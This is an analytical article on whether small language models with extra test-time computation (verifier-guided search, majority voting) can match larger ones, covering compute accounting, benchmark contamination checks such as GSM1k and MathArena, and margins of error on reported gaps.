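In best-of-N sampling, a verifier chooses among N complete solutions, as Cobbe and colleagues did with 100. The simplest rule keeps the solution with the highest score. A common refinement adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In an example with invented scores, three solutions to the bagel problem end in 8 and score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, while one ends in 38 and scores 0.9. The simple rule returns 38, but the refined rule returns 8, whose scores add up to 1.5. A majority vote is the refined rule with every score set to 1, so it needs no verifier.

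Beam search uses the verifier earlier, to score each step of an unfinished solution. This requires a process verifier, often called a process reward model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes beam search with N candidates and M continuations per surviving candidate. With N = 16 and M = 4, the model writes 16 versions of the first step, the verifier scores them, and the best four survive. The model then writes four continuations of each survivor, 16 in total, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are finished or 40 rounds have passed. Beam search spends less computation on bad beginnings, but one wrong score early on can misdirect the whole search.

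In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, and ran beam search with two different verifiers. With the first verifier, the search ended after 890 tokens at 660, which contains a 6, but the verifier still scored the last line at 0.81. With the second, the search reached the right answer, 2220, after 2,419 tokens. Searches with the second verifier were generally nearly twice as long for the same N, so N is a poor measure of the computation used.

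A better estimate starts from the arithmetic. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so

answering cost ≈ 2 × active parameters × generated tokens

and pretraining costs about 6 × parameters × training tokens. A verifier adds roughly 2 × its own parameters for every token it reads. *LATTS* (2025), a paper on adaptive search, also counts the tokens in rejected candidates, which is the only fair way to do it, since the model had to write them before anything could reject them.

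### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, on 500 MATH problems. They fine-tuned the small version separately to act as a verifier and to revise its own earlier answers. The revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among its versions. They compared the small models with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer, using greedy decoding.

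They matched the two on total computation, pretraining included. Let T be the number of pretraining tokens and A the number of tokens the model will generate over its working life. The large model, M times the size, costs M times as much both to train and to run. Whatever the small model saves on training it may spend on answering, so each question gets

M + 3(M − 1) × T/A

times the small model's ordinary computation. With M = 14 and A/T set to 0.16, 0.79 and 22, as Snell and colleagues set them, that works out at about 258, 63 and 16. Only 14 of each figure pays for the large model's more expensive answer. The rest is credit for cheaper training, and it shrinks as people use the model more.

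The results depended on the difficulty of the question and this allowance. On easy questions with the largest allowance, the revising model beat the large one by 21.6% in relative terms. It led by 3.5% on medium questions with the middle allowance and trailed by 37.2% on hard questions with the smallest allowance. Search with a verifier led by 19.1% in the first case and trailed by 35.6% and 52.9% in the other two.

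Snell and colleagues sorted the problems by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, so "easy" means easy for that model. On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress, which makes sense because a verifier can only pick a right answer if the model produces one. The comparison left out the computation used for this sorting, which at 2,048 attempts per problem was eight times the largest search budget they tried.

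The claim that extra computation can substitute for size therefore holds where the small model already had some success. Even there, the small model had special training in mathematics and many attempts, while the large one had neither. The conference version, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters* (2025), doubles the computation counted for answering to four operations per parameter per token, to include the verifier. It keeps the allowances of 258, 63 and 16 but halves the assumed amount of use. With the original amounts of use, the largest allowance would have fallen to about 136. When an appendix replaces the verifier with a plain majority vote, the small model generally loses to the larger one.

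### Can a 1B model surpass a 405B one?

Snell and colleagues used Google's closed models and released no code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried the same approach with Meta's Llama models in *Scaling test-time compute*. On MATH-500, the 1-billion-parameter model with search beat the 8-billion-parameter model, and the 3-billion-parameter model with search beat the 70-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues then reported a similar result with a larger gap in model size.

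| Llama model and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, search | 66.2 | 16.7 |
| 1B, search with N = 512 | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| 3B, search | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| 70B, one greedy answer | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| 405B, one greedy answer | 71.4 | 23.3 |

The paper's title is based on the second row, where the 1B model leads the 405B model by 0.8 points on MATH-500, or four problems out of 500. On AIME 2024, the 1B model solved three problems and the 405B model solved seven. The 1B model had solved five AIME problems with the smaller search budget, although with 30 problems the drop could easily be chance. The 3B result is stronger, because the 3B model leads the 405B model on both benchmarks, by 21 problems on MATH-500 and two on AIME.

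A footnote weakens the 1B result further. In some replies, that model did not put its answer in the box that the marking software looks for, so Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to extract its answers. They don't mention doing this for the 405B model. Extracting an answer is different from solving the problem, but the experiments on marking showed that format alone can change a score by far more than 0.8 points.

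The verifier is a larger hidden component. Liu and colleagues tested verifiers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters but don't say which one produced these rows. Elsewhere they report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter one, and their main summary of search results uses the higher figure. If the 1B model also used the 72B verifier, the system that beat the 405B model had 73 billion parameters, or 105 billion including the answer extractor.

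That summary also shows the effect of search on larger models, although it has no row for the 405B model. These are the MATH-500 scores for the Qwen2.5 family.

| Qwen2.5 size | One greedy answer | Majority vote | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| 3B | 64.0 | 77.0 | 87.6 |
| 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The 3B model with search beats the 72B model's single answer by 3.8 points, which splits into 8.0 points that search adds to the 72B model and −4.2 for the difference in size:

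87.6 − 83.8 = (91.8 − 83.8) + (87.6 − 91.8)

Search helps small models much more than large ones. The gap between the 0.5B and 72B models falls from 52.2 points with one answer to 40.0 with a vote and 15.4 with search. Between the 7B and 72B models, it falls from 7.0 to 0.8. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since every model with 7 billion or more parameters ends near 91%. Part probably comes from the verifier, which supplies the same mathematical knowledge to every model.

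Liu and colleagues also chose their search methods using experiments on the same two benchmarks they report, whereas Snell and colleagues chose theirs on one half of their test problems and measured performance on the other half.

The gain from search is smaller on hard problems. With the 72B verifier, Qwen2.5-7B reaches 36.7% on AIME 2024. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scores 63.3% with a single answer and 83.3% with search. According to the abstract, the distilled model with search beats DeepSeek R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but in the results table it scores 95.2% on MATH-500 against R1's 97.3%, so it beats R1 only on AIME.

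### What the 3B model's answers cost

Liu and colleagues also argue that the small models are cheaper to run. They put the cost of answering at 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations for the 3B model with search and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model, a saving of 28%. Dividing by two operations per parameter gives the number of tokens. If the totals cover the 500 problems of MATH-500, they come to about

- 3.07 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 3 × 10⁹) ÷ 500 ≈ 100,000 tokens per problem for the 3B model
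- 4.25 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 405 × 10⁹) ÷ 500 ≈ 1,000 tokens per problem for the 405B model.

The largest budget in most of the experiments is 256 solutions, which would take about 100,000 tokens at 400 tokens each.

The paper never mentions the verifier's cost, and its cost table follows the 2024 formula of Snell and colleagues, which left the verifier out. Suppose it had V billion parameters and read every token once. The small system's cost, as a multiple of the large model's, would be

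0.72 × (3 + V) ÷ 3

which is 2.4 for a 7B verifier and about 18 for a 72B one (17 if the 3B model's parameter count is taken as 3.2 billion). The number of problems cancels out, so this doesn't depend on the guess about MATH-500. The two systems would cost the same with a verifier of about 1.2 billion parameters, and the smallest one that Liu and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion. So on their own figures, the 3B model probably beat the 405B model at a higher computing cost.

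The comparison with DeepSeek R1 has a different problem. The table gives R1 4.03 × 10¹⁸ operations for answering, about five times the figure for the distilled 7B model with search. It appears to count all 671 billion of R1's parameters for every token, because its pretraining figure matches DeepSeek's published training set of 14.8 trillion tokens only on that assumption. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion parameters per token. Counting only those reduces R1's figure to about 2.2 × 10¹⁷, so the 7B model uses 3.7 times as many operations as R1, even without counting a verifier.

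The paper's claim of a 100-fold to 1,000-fold saving in total computation is about training, because answering 500 questions takes so little computation compared with pretraining that the totals equal the pretraining figures to three digits. The actual savings are 225-fold for the 3B model and 79-fold for the 7B model, excluding the pretraining of the verifier and the R1 teacher.

### Dividing a budget between questions and models

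Later work has mostly examined how best to use a fixed amount of computation. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight open models, from 7 to 235 billion parameters, under identical conditions on four reasoning datasets and found that no single method was always best. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that step-by-step search worked better for small models and best-of-N for large ones. A comparison that uses beam search for every model may therefore favour the small ones, even if it looks fair.

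Verifiers that only output a score use less computation than those that write out an argument about each solution, much as VibeThinker-3B does when it checks its own claims. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, found that score-only verifiers are often weaker on their own. When combined with a majority vote, though, they beat verifiers that write arguments by up to 15.3% on AIME 2025 for the same total computation, because using less computation on checking leaves more for generating attempts.

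Varying the number of attempts per question also saves computation. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026), a lightweight classifier sets how many times the model answers each question (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) before a majority vote. With an average of about three attempts on 200 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4%, compared with 51.5% when the extra attempts were assigned at random. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.8% with one attempt per question and 57.5% with the same adaptive method.

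The scores in Zhai and colleagues' experiment look too low, however. They got 49.5% with one answer per problem on levels 2 to 4, while Liu and colleagues measured 76.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, which includes the hardest level. Marking that rejects correct answers would explain the low scores, and it would also narrow the measured gap between the two models.

### Counting in dollars

Outsiders can't count the operations a closed model uses because they don't know its size, so *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured cost in money instead. The study compared five cheaper models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answering once, and included the cost of every call, even those that chose between answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best overall of the five. The table shows its accuracy and average cost per task, with the best-scoring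 of three methods that used extra attempts.

| Tasks | Opus 5.5, once | Flash, once | Flash, best with extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (60) | 95.0% ($0.103) | 76.7% ($0.051) | 86.7% ($0.176) |
| Contest programming (100) | 93.0% ($0.028) | 99.0% ($0.013) | 99.0% ($0.027) |
| Multi-step tasks in apps (160) | 92.5% ($0.097) | 48.7% ($0.020) | 51.2% ($0.020) |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 43.3% ($1.930) | 10.0% ($0.307) | 10.0% ($0.363) |

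Flash beats Opus on programming at half the price, without extra attempts. In mathematics, extra attempts close more than half the gap to Opus but cost 70% more than Opus does. They hardly help on the other two kinds of task, where an agent works in an app or at a command line. The agent changes things as it goes, so it can't try a task several times and keep the best result. Yang and colleagues therefore had the models draft several plans and carry out only one.

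More computation sometimes lowered the score. In programming, models scored 8.6 points lower on average when they wrote three programs and chose among them than when they answered once. Much of the loss occurred because the system submitted nothing when the judging step returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at no extra computing cost. Choosing the program that passed the most examples printed in the question gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, against 376 when the model judged the programs itself, and its computing cost was 12% to 49% lower. Running code against tests is an accurate check that takes little computation, so there is good reason to expect small models to gain more from repeated attempts in programming than in areas without such a check.

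Price per token was a poor guide to price per task. GLM-5 costs $3.20 per million output tokens and Opus 5.5 costs $20, yet a programming answer cost $0.103 with GLM-5 and $0.028 with Opus 5.5, evidently because GLM-5 wrote far more. GLM-5 was right 66% of the time, compared with 93% for Opus 5.5.

### Effort levels and whole curves

Many recent models have effort settings like those of gpt-oss, so developers can plot a curve of scores against computation instead of a single point. *LATTS* treats one method as better than another only if its curve is at least as high at every budget. If two curves cross, the better method depends on the budget, and a developer who reports only one point from each curve can choose a budget that favours their preferred method.

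Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published such curves for two of its own models in *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters with 12 billion active, and Inkling has 975 billion with 41 billion active. The company ran both at effort levels from "minimal" to "xhigh" and estimated operations with the formula given above. On Humanity's Last Exam, Inkling-Small's best score was 31.6% and Inkling's was 29.7%. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling-Small's curve lies above Inkling's throughout, so Inkling would not be the more efficient choice on that benchmark at any effort level.

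Other tests have only one point per model, at maximum effort. The formula turns the published token counts into operations.

| Test | Inkling-Small: score, tokens, operations | Inkling: score, tokens, operations |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating on professional tasks) | 1269, 23,000, 0.55 × 10¹⁵ | 1238, 28,600, 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| τ³-Banking (success rate) | 15.5%, 5,100, 0.12 × 10¹⁵ | 23.7%, 8,400, 0.69 × 10¹⁵ |

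On the first test, the smaller model does slightly better with about a quarter of the computation. On the second, it does worse with less than a fifth, and one measurement isn't enough to tell whether it would catch up if it generated more text. The formula also leaves out the computation used to read text, which can be most of the total in long tasks with tools.

Inkling-Small and Inkling differ in training as well as size. The company began training Inkling-Small later, with a different mix of data and an improved recipe, and had earlier trained a preview version partly on guidance from Inkling. Inkling still does better on knowledge and factual accuracy. The curves are good evidence for choosing between the two, but weaker evidence that a smaller model would have done better with the same training.

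### What to hold equal

Comparisons should match total parameters when memory is the limit, as on a phone or a laptop. The count should include everything that has to be loaded, so a 1B model with a 72B verifier counts as 73B. Loading the two in turn would save memory but take longer.

Matching token counts is a fair way to compare two methods on the same model. Gao and colleagues drew 40 samples per question from Codex, which used about 40 times as many tokens as a single answer, and that ratio is a fair measure of the extra computation. The token count is a poor measure across models of different sizes, because a token from a 405B model takes 135 times as many operations as one from a 3B model.

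The number of operations is the best measure for testing whether extra attempts can replace model size. The count should use active parameters and include the verifier and the rejected candidates. It should include pretraining only if the decision is which model to train. For a company choosing between two finished models, the credit that Snell and colleagues gave the small model for its lower pretraining computation is irrelevant. Without that credit, the small model is allowed 14 times its ordinary computation, regardless of how much it is used.

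Price is a useful measure for customers, and it is the only common unit when a developer doesn't disclose a model's size. But it also reflects profit margins and discounts. DeepSeek charges about half as much off-peak, so a comparison with Flash can depend on the time of day, and results in dollars should include the date.

Two methods that use the same number of operations can differ many times over in how long they take, which matters when someone is waiting for the answer. With enough hardware, forty independent samples can run in parallel and take little longer than the slowest of them. Revisions have to run one after another, and beam search has to stop for the verifier after every step.

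## Retests on new or altered problems and by independent evaluators

GSM8K, MATH and the old AIME papers are on the internet with their solutions, and developers train models on text from the internet. A good score on them can therefore come partly from memory, which is the simplest form of contamination. Developers usually filter out training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark, but a reworded problem can get through.

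A score can also overstate a model's ability when no test questions have leaked into its training data. Developers often train small models on synthetic problems that resemble the benchmark, as with TinyGSM and VibeThinker. A small model trained this way does learn mathematics, but it may become better at one style of question than at mathematics in general. Repeated tuning has a similar effect. A team that tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one with the best GSM8K score has fitted its choice to that test, even if the model never trained on the test questions.

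A simple calculation gives some idea of who should lose most on fresh problems. Suppose a share q of the test has leaked, the model always gets leaked problems right, and it solves the rest at a rate s. Then

score = q + (1 − q) × s

and the leak has added q × (1 − s). With a tenth of the test leaked, a model that could solve half the problems unaided gains 5 points, and one that could solve 95% gains half a point. So the weaker model should lose more on a retest. Small models are often the weaker ones, but a small model that is truly good at the task has little to lose.

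Large models are also exposed to benchmark contamination. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says the company dropped the benchmark, which tests software repairs, because of flawed tests and leakage into training data. Its section on contamination covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which is a small specialised model.

### GSM1k: new problems in the old style

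The cleanest check is to write a new test that matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 2,108 problems without help from any language model, each with a set number of solution steps. Other people then solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded those where the answers disagreed. A final audit and further cuts to match the size of GSM8K's answers left 1,205 problems, called GSM1k.

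The new test does seem to match. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the odd one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier. (Zhang and colleagues also tried two models trained on data from before 2021 and found little difference, but those models were so weak at arithmetic that they had little accuracy to lose.)

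They then ran each model on both tests with the same five worked examples. The largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points. Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Gemma and Code Llama families did so to a lesser extent. The strongest models of the time scored about the same on both tests, and some Claude models scored higher on GSM1k. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard scored substantially lower on GSM1k, as one would expect if their developers had been tuning for the leaderboard.

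Small models did lose more in this study, but size doesn't look like the cause. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral had cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it was good enough to solve new problems regardless of what it had seen in training, which fits the calculation above. Azerbayev and colleagues' smaller Llemma models also suggest that size isn't the cause, because they showed minimal overfitting even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

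Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Scores tended to drop further for models that assigned it a higher probability, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, one of the most overfitted models, did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a verifier that scored individual steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training exposed the model to information about what correct GSM8K solutions look like. If so, searching the training data for leaked questions would have found nothing. This matters for small models because developers often train them with such verifiers.

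### Altered problems and random ones

Writing a thousand problems by hand is expensive, so other researchers alter existing ones, as in GSM-Hard and the later GSM-Symbolic (2024). Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that altered problems still need the same reasoning as the originals. A model that has learned the solution to the original can reuse it, so a small drop in score on the altered problems doesn't prove that the original score was free of contamination.

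The same doubt applies to the robustness tests that Srivastava and colleagues ran on their 72 small models. They chose three benchmarks published after June 2024, so that models trained earlier could not have seen them. One tests whether models can find errors in worked solutions, MR-GSM8K tests intermediate steps, and GSM-Plus uses questions altered to trip models up. They report that Qwen2.5-32B rivals GPT-4-Turbo on intermediate steps. But MR-GSM8K and GSM-Plus are new versions of GSM8K questions, which had been public since 2021.

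Srivastava and colleagues tested models on a sorting task. They generated random lists of 8, 16 or 32 numbers, which the models could not have memorised, and counted an answer as right only if the whole list was in order. The table gives the average over all the list types beside the GSM8K score.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 36.4 | 7.8 |
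| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 84.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 91.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 83.5 | 60.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 86.8 | 60.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leads Llama 3.1 8B by 8.3 points on GSM8K but trails it by 2.4 on sorting. The smallest Qwen model also beats a Llama model twice its size on GSM8K but loses to it on sorting. Qwen's developers may have trained harder on school mathematics, or GSM8K may have been in the training data. The table can't distinguish between these explanations because sorting and solving word problems are different skills.

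### Unfinished questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested directly whether Qwen2.5 had memorised benchmark questions. They gave a model the first 60% of a question and let it continue. A model that had never seen the question might guess the general drift of the rest, but would very rarely produce it word for word. The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest word for word.

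| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (American contests below AIME level) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0% respectively. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH-500 questions. The mathematics-trained Qwen model also reproduced far more of MATH-500 than the general Qwen model of the same size, so specialising a model in mathematics can expose it to more of the test.

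### Training with random rewards

Wu and colleagues investigated why other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on standard mathematics benchmarks even when reinforcement learning rewarded their answers at random, while Llama models did not. They reproduced this result with the same training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably when each answer had a 50% chance of a reward whether or not it was right, and also when answers were rewarded for matching a common wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse.

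Much of Qwen's gain came from the prompt format. The base model scores much lower when the question is in the chat layout used for training, and training with random rewards mostly raised it back to its score without that layout.

Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism for the rest. The training algorithm limits how far each update can move a token's probability, in their example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. When rewards are random, pushes within that range roughly cancel out, and the algorithm pushes back any probability that strays outside it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, so its probability stays about the same. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so the algorithm can only push it back up. Random rewards therefore make tokens that were already very likely even more likely.

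If a model's most likely answer is a memorised solution, training that reinforces that answer raises its score. To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues randomly generated arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares, and trained Qwen on 700 of them at a time. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

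The first half of the study is more convincing than this last step. The mechanism would work just as well on answers the model was sure of because it understood the problem. Qwen was much less sure of its tokens on the long random calculations, so random rewards might have failed there even without a leak. A better control would be to test random-reward training on new MATH-style competition problems, such as AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5 showed no sign of memorisation but does fairly well.

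### What this means for small models built on Qwen2.5

Both VibeThinker models started from Qwen2.5 models, as did many of the small reasoning models in Liu and colleagues' search experiments. Any claim about them that depends on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 now looks doubtful, including VibeThinker-1.5B's half-point lead over DeepSeek R1 on AIME 2024. A new training method that raises Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 may only be helping the model recall what it had already memorised, so Wu and colleagues recommend testing on newer benchmarks and on a second family of models.

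The study does not imply that these models can't reason, or that their scores on later exams come from memory. Given the first 60% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5 could not complete any of them, so the base model's memory can't explain VibeThinker-1.5B's 70-point rise on that exam. Weibo's later training could have introduced some contamination, since AIME 2025 had been public for months by then. Weibo says it removed overlapping text. However, Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems had already appeared online in a similar form, and a filter for the exam's wording would miss those.

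Wu and colleagues' main tests also used 7-billion-parameter models, not the smaller ones that Weibo started from. The general and mathematical versions differed so much on MATH-500 that one can't assume the same figures for other models.

### MathArena: competitions as they appear

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, avoids most of these problems by testing models on mathematics competitions shortly after they take place. Balunovic and colleagues run each model four times on each problem, using its developer's recommended settings, and people check the cases where the marking software looks wrong.

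They also used human contestants to look for contamination in AIME 2024. A model that beats, say, 90% of the contestants in 2025 should do about as well against those of 2024. Many models had inflated scores on the 2024 exam, 10 to 20 points higher than this predicts. The biggest outlier was QwQ-Preview-32B, a medium-sized specialised reasoning model from Qwen, which scored about 40 points higher than predicted. The discrepancy was much smaller on the less famous Harvard-MIT tournament.

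MathArena lists a model only if it competes for the top score, for the best open model or for the best value, so few small models appear. One that does is gpt-oss-20b, which averaged 80.4% over four 2025 competitions, against 79.5% for Google's much more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The two gpt-oss models cost almost the same to run, 22 and 21 cents per competition, so the smaller one saved nothing. As in Weibo's tables, the gap between them was tiny on AIME (0.8 points) and large on the Harvard-MIT tournament (15.0). It was 6.7 on the Brown University olympiad and 13.1 on Carnegie Mellon's tournament. (OpenAI released both in August 2025, after all four competitions, so MathArena can't guarantee that they had never seen the problems.)

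By October 2026, MathArena had retired its competition benchmarks because of contamination and near-saturated scores. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacements, which draw on newly published research papers. Models are asked for exact answers to questions that a recent paper has settled in ArXivMath, proofs of false statements in BrokenArXiv, and computer-checked proofs in ArXivLean. GPT-6.1 Sol leads with an expected score of 80.6%, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, gets 54.3%. On BrokenArXiv, no open model beats a strategy of always declining to prove the statement. These open models are not small, so the gap does not measure the effect of size.

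Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned one small model, Qwen3.5-2B. They used their question-writing software to produce almost 6,000 questions from older papers, had Qwen3.6-35B answer them, and trained the small model on the answers. It gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv. These gains are small compared with VibeThinker-1.5B's, although Weibo also used reinforcement learning to train that model. They may also come partly from learning the style of the questions, because the same software wrote the training questions and the test.

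### Running someone else's model

An outside team can also rerun a model on an existing benchmark, which checks the developer's test set-up more than whether the model has memorised the problems. MathArena's testers report that prompts, tool limits and failed requests can change scores substantially, so they try to reproduce the developer's figure before publishing their own. This catches mistakes, but it may also bias the results towards the developer's figure, since testers have more reason to check a surprisingly low score than one that agrees.

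There are two outside checks of gpt-oss. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) ran both model sizes ten times on a Harvard-MIT problem set that they credit to MathArena.

| Source of the Harvard-MIT scores | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted in Weibo's tables | 76.7 | 90.0 | 13.3 |
| Balunovic and colleagues | 75.0 | 90.0 | 15.0 |
| Lin and Huang | 71.0 | 85.3 | 14.3 |

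The scores vary by up to 6 points, but the gap between the two models hardly changes. Comparing Lin and Huang's figure for one model with a quoted figure for the other would give a gap of anywhere from 9 to 19 points.

In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, reran the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a model with only 27 million parameters, to test which of its components produced its score.

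Raschka asked for the same kind of experiment on VibeThinker-3B. Xu and colleagues produced its reported benchmark scores themselves, and the closest of these to an outside check is the test on new LeetCode contests. The model is open and small enough to run on a laptop, so an outsider could easily test it on unfinished AIME 2026 questions or on ArXivMath questions from the months after its release.

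### Where larger models keep an advantage

Lin and Huang compared the two sizes of gpt-oss, and Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters, to see what the larger model does better when nothing else differs. These are the average scores by subject.

| Subject | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gain | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.3 | 68.4 | 4.1 | 62.1 | 71.2 | 9.0 |
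| Physics | 55.6 | 62.9 | 7.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 1.8 |
| Chemistry | 62.2 | 73.2 | 11.0 | 50.6 | 68.0 | 17.4 |
| Programming | 55.3 | 58.6 | 3.3 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 1.3 |

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, leads in every subject. Its lead is largest in chemistry, at 22.3 points on GPQA's questions, compared with only 2.9 in physics. Weibo's compression hypothesis would explain this difference if the chemistry questions need more facts, but size also helps on hard mathematics, with gpt-oss-120b leading by 12.0 points on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

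Lin and Huang then picked out the questions that the larger model got right at least six more times out of ten than the smaller one, which were about 4% of the questions for each pair of models. Gemini 3 Pro read the two models' reasoning side by side and listed what the larger one had done better, and software sorted nearly 4,000 of these descriptions into groups. The recurring theme was what Lin and Huang call constraint-guided reasoning. The larger model works out which conditions the answer must meet and uses them to rule out possibilities, while the smaller one tends to try possibilities.

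That sounds plausible, but the method was biased towards finding it. The prompt stated which model was correct and asked for general reasoning skills with the details of the problem removed. If the smaller model had only lacked a fact about a chemical reaction, Gemini would probably still have described the difference as a reasoning skill. Lin and Huang also didn't run the procedure on questions where the smaller model did better. If Gemini had also listed use of constraints as the smaller model's strength there, the theme would reflect what correct solutions look like in general and have little to do with size. The score gaps are the firmer result because they don't depend on this procedure.

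## Repeated runs and the margin of error

Several of the small-model wins described so far are by only three or four problems, and a lead that small can be luck. A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. The benchmark is also only one selection of the many problems its creators could have written, and it may happen to suit one of the models. Running the benchmark again reduces the luck from sampling but not the luck from the choice of problems.

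### The margin on a gap

If a model answers each of n problems once and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This is the typical distance between the measured score and the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar problems. About 95% of the time, the two lie within 1.96 standard errors of each other. For the gap between two models tested separately, the errors combine:

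SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error is 1.24 points for Codex writing Python (72.0%) and 1.36 points for PaLM-540B (56.9%). The standard error of the difference is therefore 1.84 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 3.6 points either side of Codex's 15.1-point lead. The table applies the same calculation to other gaps.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Lead | 95% margin |
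|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with Python over PaLM-540B | GSM8K | 15.1 | ±3.6 |
| Codex over PaLM-540B, both with chain of thought | GSM8K | 8.7 | ±3.7 |
| Codex with Python over Codex with chain of thought | GSM8K | 6.4 | ±3.5 |
| Codex with Python over PaLM-540B, majority@40 | GSM8K | 6.0 | ±3.2 |
| Codex with Python over Codex with chain of thought, majority@40 | GSM8K | 2.4 | ±3.1 |
| Codex with Python over Minerva-540B, majority@40 | GSM8K | 1.9 | ±3.1 |
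| Llama 3B with search over Llama 405B | MATH-500 | 4.2 | ±5.5 |
| Llama 1B with search over Llama 405B | MATH-500 | 0.8 | ±5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B over gpt-oss-120b | GPQA Diamond | 1.6 | ±7.7 |
| Llama 3B with search over Llama 405B | AIME 2024 | 6.7 | ±22 |

The famous Codex lead is far too large to be luck, and so are the two parts it splits into. With majority voting, Codex's lead over PaLM holds up, but its leads over Minerva and over its own chain of thought are within the margin. (The margins cover luck only and make no allowance for differences in prompts or marking.)

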